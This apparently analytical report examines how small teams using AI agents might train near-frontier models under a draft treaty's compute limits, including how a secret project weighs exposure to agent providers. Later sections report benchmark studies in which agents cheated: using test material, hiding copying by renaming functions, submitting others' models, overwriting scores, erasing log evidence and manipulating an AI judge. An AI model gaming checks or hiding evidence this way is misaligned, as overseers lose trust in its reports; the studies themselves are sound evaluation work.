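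The 32-billion-parameter model was trained entirely by imitation, so it also provides no evidence about reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues had too little compute to try reinforcement learning on a model larger than 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they published the tasks, the pass-or-fail scoring, the batch size and the algorithm (RLOO, a relative of the method above). The main run took about 46 hours on 24 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the remaining settings. Another team therefore has most of what it needs to repeat the small run, but it is not known whether the recipe works at 32 billion parameters.

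The small runs also show why imitation usually comes before reinforcement learning. Without imitation, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on three tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%, probably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn much. After the model had trained on 10,000 worked examples, reinforcement learning raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%. Across all seven agent tests, this combination did about as well as imitation of 100,000 examples.

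In Tmax, Ivison and colleagues got further with a smaller model. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the newer Qwen3.5-9B and reached 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Much of the lead over OpenThoughts-Agent may come from the starting model. Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% before training and 29.6% afterwards on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the tasks, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026).

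Ivison and colleagues also trained the same starting model on twelve other public task collections. The resulting scores ranged from 15.9%, which is below the starting model's own score, to 28.8%. A newcomer can download plenty of tasks but needs to test which ones help.

Tmax's training took one to two days on eight servers. If each server held the usual eight H100s, the 16 chips that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities could do the same work in four to eight days. The Tmax paper has six authors and OpenThoughts-Agent has 50, but Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments to find out what works, and a team copying their recipe could skip those experiments.

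By September, the model in *T1* had scored two points higher on hard terminal tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of the spring. But it was trained for terminal tasks, and beating a general model on one kind of task doesn't make it near-frontier.

### Agents that do the post-training themselves

A team might need fewer specialists if AI agents could run this stage. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving an agent a small base model, one H100 and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. The agent gets internet access but no starter code, data or settings. The benchmark covers all 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests, and another AI model looks for cheating. The final score is an average that gives more weight to tests on which the model developers' own post-training raised scores less.

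In March 2026, the best agent on *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without further training, or 18.1% with a few solved examples in the prompt, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. A later conference version of the paper reported a score of 27.9% for the best agent.

Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

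| Test | After training by GPT-5.6 Sol | Alibaba's finished version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| GPQA, science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| BFCL, use of software tools | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| HealthBench, health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

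The base model averaged 4.5%, so the agent closed about 79% of the gap between it and Alibaba's version. In March, the best agent had closed 36%, although that figure covers all four base models. More capable models, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, have come out since GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes generating practice tasks to train agents specifically for post-training.

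The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because an agent trains a separate model for each test, whereas Alibaba's single version has to do everything. PostTrainBench also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because most agents in the March tests never tried it. Only Claude models did, and Opus 4.6 used it in 3% of its tasks. Ten hours on one chip is far too little for the kind of run a near-frontier model needs.

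The agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of its 84 runs, and in one case it had renamed functions, which hid the copying. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one base model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. A small team that delegated post-training to such agents would still need someone who could tell real improvements from fake ones.

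### How much of a barrier this stage is

The case that reinforcement learning is the main obstacle for a small team rests partly on the cost of good tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that using one task in a leading laboratory's training run would soon cost $480 in computing, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. A laboratory that used the task in five runs would spend $2,400. The three argued that saving money on tasks makes little sense when computing costs so much, and predicted that laboratories would move from generated tasks to expensive handmade ones, which their company, Mechanize, sells.

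The argument is sound for a frontier laboratory but much weaker for a small project. Tmax's training used 500 × 8 = 4,000 groups of attempts. Each group cost about $2, counting chips at $2 per hour and the $3,150 that Ivison and colleagues estimate for isolated computers at Daytona's prices. By Erdil and colleagues' reasoning, a project whose runs cost this little has no reason to pay $2,000 for a task. A near-frontier model would fall between these cases, because each token costs more and the attempts are longer than in Tmax's training.

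AI-written tasks are also becoming plentiful. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a loop that produced 37,484 of them. *SCALECUA* (2026) used AI agents to propose and check tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and got more than 24,000. Nearly 3,000 of those were good enough for reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues used closed models to write and repair their tasks, which would leave records with the providers. But they also got strong gains when the model in training wrote its own tasks, so a team could do without a closed model.

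The evidence so far suggests that open tasks are lowering the barrier, but only for skills that a program can check. Nobody has shown that two or three people can use them to make a good general model. Even for coding, tests can confirm that a program works but not that its design is sensible, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst against Alibaba's version in creative writing. The closest examples of general models from small laboratories are INTELLECT-3, which credits 22 people, and Arcee's April version of Trinity, which took about two more months of post-training.

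*Post-training* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, describes post-training on dozens to hundreds of chips as work for one person or a small team of generalists, and on thousands of chips as work for several managed teams. A project with a few hundred chips could reasonably assign two or three people to this stage, with one running generation and training and the others repairing checkers and reading the model's attempts. They could add one kind of task at a time, which would take longer but not require more people. How many months that would take for a general model is unknown, because the small published runs each focused on a narrow range of skills.

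## AI agents in place of engineers

Most of the headcounts so far come from projects in which people wrote and debugged the code. If copying a published model that way took 260 person-weeks, an invented figure, one person would need about five years. AI agents can now do much of this work. In October 2026, the San Francisco startup Mirendil announced that one researcher, directing agents, had pretrained a large coding model in three and a half months.

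### Mirendil-Base

Mirendil said in a post called "Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team" that its model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and cost under $10 million. That sum covered the agents' tokens, the data processing and all the research experiments, according to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026).

According to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), the company's researcher and AI agents started from an empty code repository. They used general libraries such as PyTorch and looked to popular open-source projects as examples, but they didn't use an existing pretraining framework. This made the job harder than it would be for a team copying existing work. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, including the data pipeline and the training software. They also ran the experiments and tracked down errors.

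All the training data was public and came from GitHub, web pages and open datasets. Mirendil says it bought no data, distilled no other model and used no synthetic text. Its result suggests that public data can make a large model capable, at least in coding. Code is a favourable case, though, because programmers publish so much of it.

A run on this budget could easily break the draft treaty. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours. At the speed Ai2 reached with Olmo 3, those would perform:

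(5 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Experiments and the agents' tokens took part of the money. Even if only a fifth of the money went to the final run, that run would have slightly exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that the researcher still chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. The researcher also stepped in at critical moments, which 字母榜 compares to applying the brakes.

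Three and a half months is about 15 person-weeks. The budget for a human team allowed 185 person-weeks for everything except post-training, so the agents may have cut the labour by more than 90%. This estimate is rough because that budget is invented and Mirendil was not copying a recipe exactly.

Agents affect the three limits on team size differently. They remove most of the hours of work, and they can watch a run at night, which reduces the need for a rota. They do less to reduce the range of skills the team needs, because whoever remains has to understand every job well enough to notice when an agent has done it badly.

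### Reasons for caution

One researcher is the minimum number of people behind Mirendil-Base. 字母榜 reports that the company had about 20 staff, all researchers and engineers from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, had both worked at Anthropic, where Mehta started an effort to automate AI research. A researcher with such colleagues can ask them why a run looks odd, and probably has better tools for directing agents than an outsider could download. A government could not count on one good engineer with an AI subscription to get the same result. If the project had been secret, many of the 20 staff would probably have known about it too.

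Mirendil also had a reason to present the result favourably. It develops tools for automating AI research, and it announced a $1 billion funding round three weeks after the post. There seems to be no independent evaluation of the model.

The published comparison covers one ability, predicting code. Mirendil tested its model and five others on seven repositories that it had kept out of the training data, and measured cross-entropy loss, the kind of prediction error that pretraining reduces. Kimi K3 had the lowest loss at 0.193. Mirendil-Base came second at 0.222, ahead of GLM-5.3 and the base models of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron.

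This test favors Mirendil-Base, which specializes in coding, while general models such as K3 also have to store knowledge of many other subjects. K3 had also been through post-training, which usually makes a model somewhat worse at plain prediction. As 字母榜 points out, K3's real lead is therefore probably larger than its lead on this test. Post-training may also explain part of Mirendil-Base's win over GLM-5.3, but it can't explain the wins over other base models.

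In October, Mirendil was only beginning post-training, which had been the hardest part to staff at Arcee. By November the company had a product in private beta, according to AiSeek's *Mirendil Raises $1B in Series A to Expand Access* (2026). The product may eventually let outsiders judge more than prediction.

Two larger models were still in pretraining in October. Mirendil-Base-Large, with 0.5 to 2 trillion parameters, had completed 80% of its run. Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion, had completed 19% and was already close to Large's score at that point. Both would be stronger evidence than the first model if they finished well, because XL could be at least as large as Kimi K3.

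Another startup, Recursive, has carried a similar project through to a usable model, though a much smaller one. *Introducing Flint* describes a coding model with 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, that a "small team of people and agents" built from scratch in under four months. The company's automated research system helped with nearly every part. Recursive reports that Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on several tests of coding agents, including Terminal-Bench 2.1. This is some evidence that agents can help with post-training as well as pretraining. But "small" could mean five people or twenty, so Flint doesn't support any particular headcount.

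### How far to trust prediction loss

Prediction loss was a poor guide to test scores in *PreTrainBench*, a benchmark from December 2026. The benchmark gives an agent 16 H100s and 24 hours to pretrain a model, then scores that model on 22 tests. Gemini 4 Neon's model scored 35.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra's scored 34.7%. Some small models built by people score lower, and others score higher.

One likely reason is that loss is an average over every token. Many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, are easy to guess. A model can get better at predicting these without getting better at the few choices that determine whether the program works.

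Second place in Mirendil's comparison is therefore weak evidence that Mirendil-Base would come second on real coding tasks. After post-training, it could fall behind GLM-5.3 or come closer to K3. The loss does show that the training run basically worked, since a model with a serious training fault would be unlikely to predict unfamiliar code so well.

Other developers still find loss useful. Cursor found that versions of a Qwen model that predicted code better also scored higher after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its own base models predict unseen code. Raschka (2026) cites these measurements in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as evidence that pretraining continues to improve.

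A narrower measure may work better. Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, trained small models only on records of coding agents at work, and measured how well they predicted the commands and edits in 495 unseen sessions. Chai calculated the loss per byte so that models with different tokenizers could be compared directly. Chai used this measure to choose the architecture and training method before any model attempted real tasks, and it tracked the number of tasks the models later solved. The largest model, with 905 million parameters, solved 34 of 91 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

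Loss seems most informative when the models are closely related and the text resembles the work they will do. Mirendil compared unrelated models on ordinary code, so its figures are harder to interpret than Cursor's or Chai's.

The company had no easy alternative for testing a base model on agent work. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) notes that no established method existed, because base models often break the format that agent software expects. Conventional tests of base models would still have helped. Arcee, for example, used them to compare Trinity's base model with Zhipu's.

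### Finding recipes and inventing them

A criticism of PreTrainBench is that agents with internet access may be finding good recipes, not inventing them. This matters a lot for a team that wants to pass the frontier. But a team that only wants to match the best open models needs agents that can find a published recipe and make it work, which is roughly the skill the benchmark tests.

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what agents can do on their own. It assigned agents six jobs in AI development, without internet access, and compared their results with established human-built software and recipes on the same hardware. For most jobs, the agents had 12 hours on four GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip. Each of the eleven agents was one of seven models running in either Claude Code or Codex.

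In the pretraining job, an agent received a basic training script and about 8 million web documents. It had to design and train a model from scratch to predict hidden documents as well as possible. In the mid-training job, the agent trained a small existing model on public data of its choice to prepare it for a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. In another job, the agent had to build reinforcement learning software and use it to train a coding agent. It also had to write software to run a 320-billion-parameter model quickly.

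| Job | Measure | Human-built baseline | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Perplexity, a form of prediction loss (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.60 |
| Mid-training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning, % | 17.5 | 31.9 | 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks solved, % | 53.9 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Running a large model | Simulated income per chip-hour, $ | 8.18 | 11.52 | 0.75 |

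Claude Opus 5.5 beat or roughly matched the baseline in all six jobs. In pretraining, the three best agents did so with smaller models and fewer tokens than the baseline, which followed Ai2's recipe for OLMo 2. The fees for Opus 5.5 were about $45 for pretraining and $425 for all six jobs, not counting the chips.

The pretraining baseline was easier to beat than it may sound, because Ai2 designed its recipe for much longer runs, while the agents could tune everything for a 12-hour deadline. The agents may also have learned published recipes during their own training, so they could draw on them even without internet access. Still, Opus 5.5 produced a working and efficient training setup in half a day without human help.

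An agent working with four chips also avoids most of the problems of a large cluster. At the failure rate of the South Korean B200 cluster, four chips would run for more than nine months between failures, while a job on 2,048 chips would stop every 13 hours. Mirendil-Base is still the main public evidence that agents can handle the engineering of a large run.

### Which jobs still need a person

A small team can now give agents part of each of the seven jobs in a training run, but how much varies widely:

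| Job | What agents can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed training and kernels | Write and debug nearly all the code | Check the results against a run known to be healthy |
| Cluster operation | Read logs, restart the job, switch to spare servers | Repair hardware and deal with faults that keep returning |
| Small experiments and configuration | Set up, run and summarise experiments | Choose which are worth the chips and which results to believe |
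| Data preparation | Write filters and compare mixtures | Read samples and approve the final mixture |
| Evaluation | Run tests and compare checkpoints | Choose the tests and look for cheating |
| Post-training | Train a model in a skill that a program can score | Combine skills and judge answers that no program can score |
| Decisions | Gather evidence and suggest options | Decide whether to continue, change or stop |

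Agents have made the most progress in writing code. A person can review this work mostly by its results, such as how fast the prediction error falls and how busy the chips are. These checks would miss some bugs, such as the seed bug in Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which left the error curve looking normal.

In cluster operation, the main saving is in night staffing. An agent that can read error logs and restart a job could replace a four-person rota with one person who answers rare calls. There is little direct evidence for this, because nobody seems to have published a record of agents handling a long series of failures on a large cluster. Two agents tested by Zhou and colleagues beat Nvidia's software at a cluster job, but that job was serving 28 finished models on 16 chips, which is a different problem from keeping one training run alive. Technicians also have to be available to replace broken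 parts.

Agents' data choices need closer review. In the mid-training job, Opus 5.5 nearly doubled the baseline's score, mostly by picking text with step-by-step reasoning. But five of the eleven agents did worse than a mixture that gave each of the 15 datasets an equal share, and four of the eleven did worse than skipping the stage. A team that accepted the first mixture an agent proposed could waste a full run on it.

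In post-training, agents do nearly as well as human-built recipes when they have a single clear target. Three closed agents roughly matched the baseline for training a coding agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed most of the gap to Alibaba's own post-training when it could train a separate model for each test. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that, besides coding, an agent has to plan repeated rounds of training, build suitable data, keep jobs stable, evaluate checkpoints and track its experiments over many hours. A general model also has to improve in many skills at once without losing others, and no agent has been publicly shown to do this alone.

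Agents' reports of their own success need the most careful checking. Rank and colleagues had already caught agents cheating in PostTrainBench. Zhou and colleagues then told agents to cheat, to test whether common safeguards would stop them. Some agents submitted hidden code that read the answers during grading. Others left a program running that overwrote the final score, or obtained forbidden training data from another model and then erased the evidence from the log.

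Adding an AI judge with a checklist did not solve the problem, because some attacks changed the judge's instructions and others planted innocent explanations that the judge accepted. Zhou and colleagues caught every attack they had tried only after they added stronger safeguards, including a log that the agent could neither read nor edit. The experiment doesn't show how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to, but in an informal run, one DeepSeek agent used forbidden models without being prompted to.

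A small team can reuse safeguards like these, but it still needs somebody who can recognise a result that is too good to be true. Most of the seven jobs seem to be at about level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, where the team saves hours but still needs the skill.

If Mirendil's account is accurate, one very able person with agents can probably take a model to the end of pretraining. A sensible leader would still want two. If each person had a 10% chance of dropping out and a 1% chance of exposing the project (both numbers are made up), adding a second person would cut the chance of losing everyone who understands the project from 10% to 1%, while raising the risk of exposure only from 1% to 2%. The second person could also question the first person's judgement.

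### Agent providers as observers

Replacing engineers with hosted AI agents leaves fewer people who could leak the project, but it exposes the work to the company that runs the agents. Everything a hosted agent reads, including code, settings and error messages, goes to that company's computers. To repair a training run, an agent usually needs to know the number of chips, the size of the model and the number of tokens processed so far. Anyone with those records could estimate the compute used from the rule C = 6ND, where C is compute in floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

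Such records could reveal more than the queries from a distillation campaign, because they would contain a detailed history of the work. An inspector could use them to estimate how close a project was to finishing.

Records of what AI agents do for customers are useful only if someone keeps and examines them. Many lawful companies train models, so a provider can't treat every question about a loss spike as suspicious. A ban on unapproved training runs above 10²² FLOP would make illegal runs easier to identify, because a provider could compare large runs with a list of approved ones. Customers have good reasons to want their code kept private, so an agreement would need to set out which records providers must keep and when inspectors may see them.

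Replacing engineers with hosted agents lowers the risk of exposure only if the provider is unlikely to notice the project and report it. Suppose each of six engineers has a 1% chance of exposing the project, and agents replace five of them. The risk from insiders falls from about 6% to 1%. But if the provider has more than about a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the project, the leader would be safer keeping all six engineers.

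A team can run open-weight agents on its own chips instead of relying on the provider, but these agents are weaker. Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores from the six jobs into an index on which the human-built baselines score 1. The three closed agents averaged 1.01 and the eight open-weight agents averaged 0.53. All eight failed submissions came from open-weight agents. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows a similar gap in a contest to make a small model train faster, where the best closed agent covered 82% of the distance to the human record and the best open-weight agent 52%.

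These averages exaggerate the disadvantage for a team that can choose a different agent for each job. Taking the best open-weight result in each of the six jobs gives an index of about 0.80, the same as Claude Opus 5 alone. The weakest job by far was writing software to run a large model, but a team can download that software instead. Without that job, the index is about 0.95. Both figures are generous because they pick the best agent for each job after the scores are known, though a real team could also give several agents the same job and keep the best result if it could tell which one that was.

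An agent's performance also depends on its setup. GLM 5.3 scored 0.66 with Claude Code and 0.37 with Codex. Open-weight agents still trail closed ones most clearly in reinforcement learning, where the best open-weight result was 18% below the human-built baseline. A private project would therefore need more human skill in reinforcement learning, which is already the hardest stage to staff.

This disadvantage may not last. If open models stay four to eight months behind, a project could run private agents as good as today's hosted ones some time between April and August 2027. Much of this work involves long tasks, where the lag is often longer, so August or later is more likely.

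A government with a leading AI company on its territory might not have to wait. It could ask the company to install a closed model on the project's own computers, which would keep the work out of the company's ordinary customer records. But some of the company's staff would have to set up the model and keep it running, and any who learned what it was for would become insiders.

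## Matching the frontier and going beyond it

Most of the small teams described so far tried to match a level that others had already reached. A government that breaks an agreement to gain an advantage has to go beyond that level. AI agents that can run a published recipe may be much less help in finding a better one.

### Why copying is cheaper than discovery

Researchers looking for a better way to train models have to test many ideas that don't work. If each test costs c and each idea works with probability p, finding one good idea costs c/p on average. When one idea in ten works, the team that discovers a good one pays for ten tests on average, while a team that reads about the result pays for one.

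A copier can also respond better to failure. When a new method makes a model worse, its inventor can't tell at first whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug. A copier knows that the method worked for somebody else, so they have good reason to keep looking for a bug.

Even a rough idea of what worked can be enough to build a competing model. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Outsiders at first knew its general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold using about half the training compute. In a standard contest, its predictions scored about 80% for similarity to the real shapes, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

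Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several laboratories produced their own within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model. Some of them may have been working on the same idea before then, so copying may not explain all of the speed. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

### A tenfold gap in compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch considered whether companies that far behind could make up the difference by inventing more efficient methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one, because if both become twice as efficient, the gap is still more than tenfold.

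Epoch expects richer AI companies to innovate at least as fast as those short of chips, because they have more compute to test new ideas and can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Still, a shortage of chips pushes researchers to look for savings. DeepSeek invented a form of attention that needs less compute, as well as the kind of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Richer companies may also avoid risky changes because a failed run costs them much more.

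The leaders also copy their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Copying takes time, too. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving during those months. Even with copying, MiniMax and Zhipu used more compute on experiments than on final runs.

Epoch thinks distillation helps poorer companies most, because it may reduce the compute they need several-fold. But it concludes that all these methods together probably don't offset a tenfold gap. It doesn't rule out an exception, such as a breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and says its evidence is limited.

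Epoch also points out that the richest laboratories made most of the important discoveries. But those laboratories employed many of the best researchers as well, so we can't use this record to separate the effect of chips from the effect of people.

DeepSeek's hiring plans fit the idea that leading the field also takes more people than following it. *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company wanted to at least double the size of every department as it pursued artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But DeepSeek was also hiring product managers, so part of the planned growth was probably for commercial work.

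### Fifty times less compute

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against Epoch's conclusion. In September, the San Francisco startup matched the prediction loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. The training cost about $500,000.

Magic measured the loss in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ q(w)

B is the number of bytes in the text, and q(w) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A byte is 8 bits, so a model with a loss of 0.2 bits per byte could in principle compress the text to a fortieth of its size.

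The test texts included Magic's own code, private code bought from other startups, recent research papers that few people had cited, and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Magic removed any document that shared a stretch of 96 characters with its training data, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the result. It then trained models with increasing amounts of compute:

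| Model and approximate compute | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, 10²¹ FLOP | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Magic, 10²² FLOP | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic, 10²³ FLOP | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

Magic fitted a curve to its own results to estimate how much compute its recipe needed to match DeepSeek's loss. The estimate was roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020. At fifty times that, DeepSeek's model would have used about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic's largest model cost about $4 million and had a lower loss than any open base model it tested. Magic estimates that reaching the same loss with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

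The gain came from tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. If thirty changes each made training 14% more efficient, together they would make it about 51 times as efficient (1.14³⁰). If one idea in ten worked, Magic would have had to test about 300 ideas to find those thirty, while somebody with the finished list could start with the thirty that worked.

From late 2024, Magic's attempts to train larger models "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and the company had to fix its bugs and build stable software before it could compare ideas properly. It also found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones, so a team can't do all of this research at small scale.

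A few dozen people seem to have been enough. Built In's jobs directory entry *Magic (magic.dev)* lists 47 employees. Such directories are often out of date, and some of the staff work on products, so fewer people probably developed the recipe. This is more than the five or six people who might copy a published model, but the organisation is still small.

Magic's result weakens Epoch's claim that poorer companies are unlikely to find savings faster than richer ones. But it doesn't show that Magic has caught up with the richest, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't release their base models, and their unpublished recipes may be just as efficient. Even among open developers, Magic's fiftyfold advantage may be shrinking. Magic puts its lead over Kimi K2 on code at 31-fold and cites a 2.5-fold improvement from K2 to K3, which would reduce the lead to about twelvefold.

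Part of the advantage also comes from specialisation. Magic is building a model for coding and AI research, and gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Its advantage over DeepSeek was 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering papers, 29-fold on physics papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Even the smallest gain is impressive, but a general-purpose model would probably show a smaller one.

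As with Mirendil-Base, low prediction loss doesn't show how well the model would do real work after post-training. Magic could test this by applying the same post-training to its own base model and DeepSeek's, then comparing the two on real tasks.

### Agents as researchers

If AI agents could find improvements like Magic's, a project might go beyond published recipes without hiring dozens of researchers. The most favourable evidence comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction loss in as few steps as possible. It has produced at least one important method, the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot and Arcee later used.

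In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 AI models made 153 attempts at the speedrun without internet access. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726. It had therefore closed this share of the gap:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 81.7%

About half of that improvement came on the first day, and the rest took more than a week. Fable 5 ran 811 experiments in 8.7 days on eight chips, or about two chip-hours per experiment.

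Most of the models proposed similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash caused by their own code as a failure of the idea. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. None of the models found a fundamentally new method.

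In an earlier round, people quickly regained the lead from AI agents. In May, agents made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). By August, the human record was well ahead of that result, though the human contestants may have had some help from AI.

Agents did much worse when Epoch asked them to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which an agent has to find a new post-training method that beats a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a method that human researchers had recently published. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access.

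On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time the share fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have relied on methods it had already learned. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

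Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still couldn't fully match it, and neither could Fable 5 when given the text. Copying a method from a paper is therefore still hard for agents, at least when the baseline is already strong. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* also reported that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements, even with detailed hints. Agents have clearly improved since then, but a small team still can't assume that an agent's first implementation of a published method will work.

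The least favourable results come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the research questions from two unpublished papers. One paper was about how to control a language model's personality, and the other about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given inputs unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips to answer each question. The papers' original authors graded the agent's results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

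The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but people had to fix only one such error.

The research itself was poor because the agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, often after tests too small to be conclusive. An AI reviewer kept pointing out serious problems, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the projects with different software and failed in similar ways, though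 it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, so the graders' bias probably doesn't explain the failure.

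### Why the tests disagree

Differences between models can't explain the gap, since Fable 5 came first in the speedrun but made no progress in InnovationEval. A shortage of chips can't explain it either, because Fable 5's speedrun took about 1,700 chip-hours, less than the 3,000 available in InnovationEval.

The speedrun rewards many small improvements, and an agent can test each one with little compute. Known techniques count as much as new ones. Prime Intellect also required eight runs with fixed random seeds before accepting a record, so an agent could not succeed by repeating one recipe until it got lucky. InnovationEval also has a numerical score, but its agents had to invent a method that beat an already strong one, and they could choose which runs to report. The two unpublished papers had no score, so the agents had to judge which results mattered and when to start again.

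*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined the best solutions from 252 combinations of model and AI research task and found that only three (1.2%) were genuinely new. Most combined established techniques. Agents that did something unusual were more likely to have found a loophole in the scoring than a valid new method.

This gives agents a better chance of repeating a success like Magic's than of inventing something like reasoning models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that efficiency is easy to measure and that agents have already improved it quickly. Magic's gains came from many separate changes, and it could judge each by prediction loss. But someone still has to decide which results from tiny models are worth testing on large ones, where each mistake costs much more.

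Agents may also make human researchers faster without replacing them. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program that further trains a model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a large gain, though again on a task with a clear score.

How far this could shrink a research team depends on the work that agents can't speed up. If agents make a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

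1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If agents make half the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, so a team of twenty could meet the same deadline as a team of forty. If agents can speed up 90% of the work by that much, the project goes about nine times as fast, and five people could replace forty. Nobody has measured this share for pretraining research at a large enough scale to show which example is closer.

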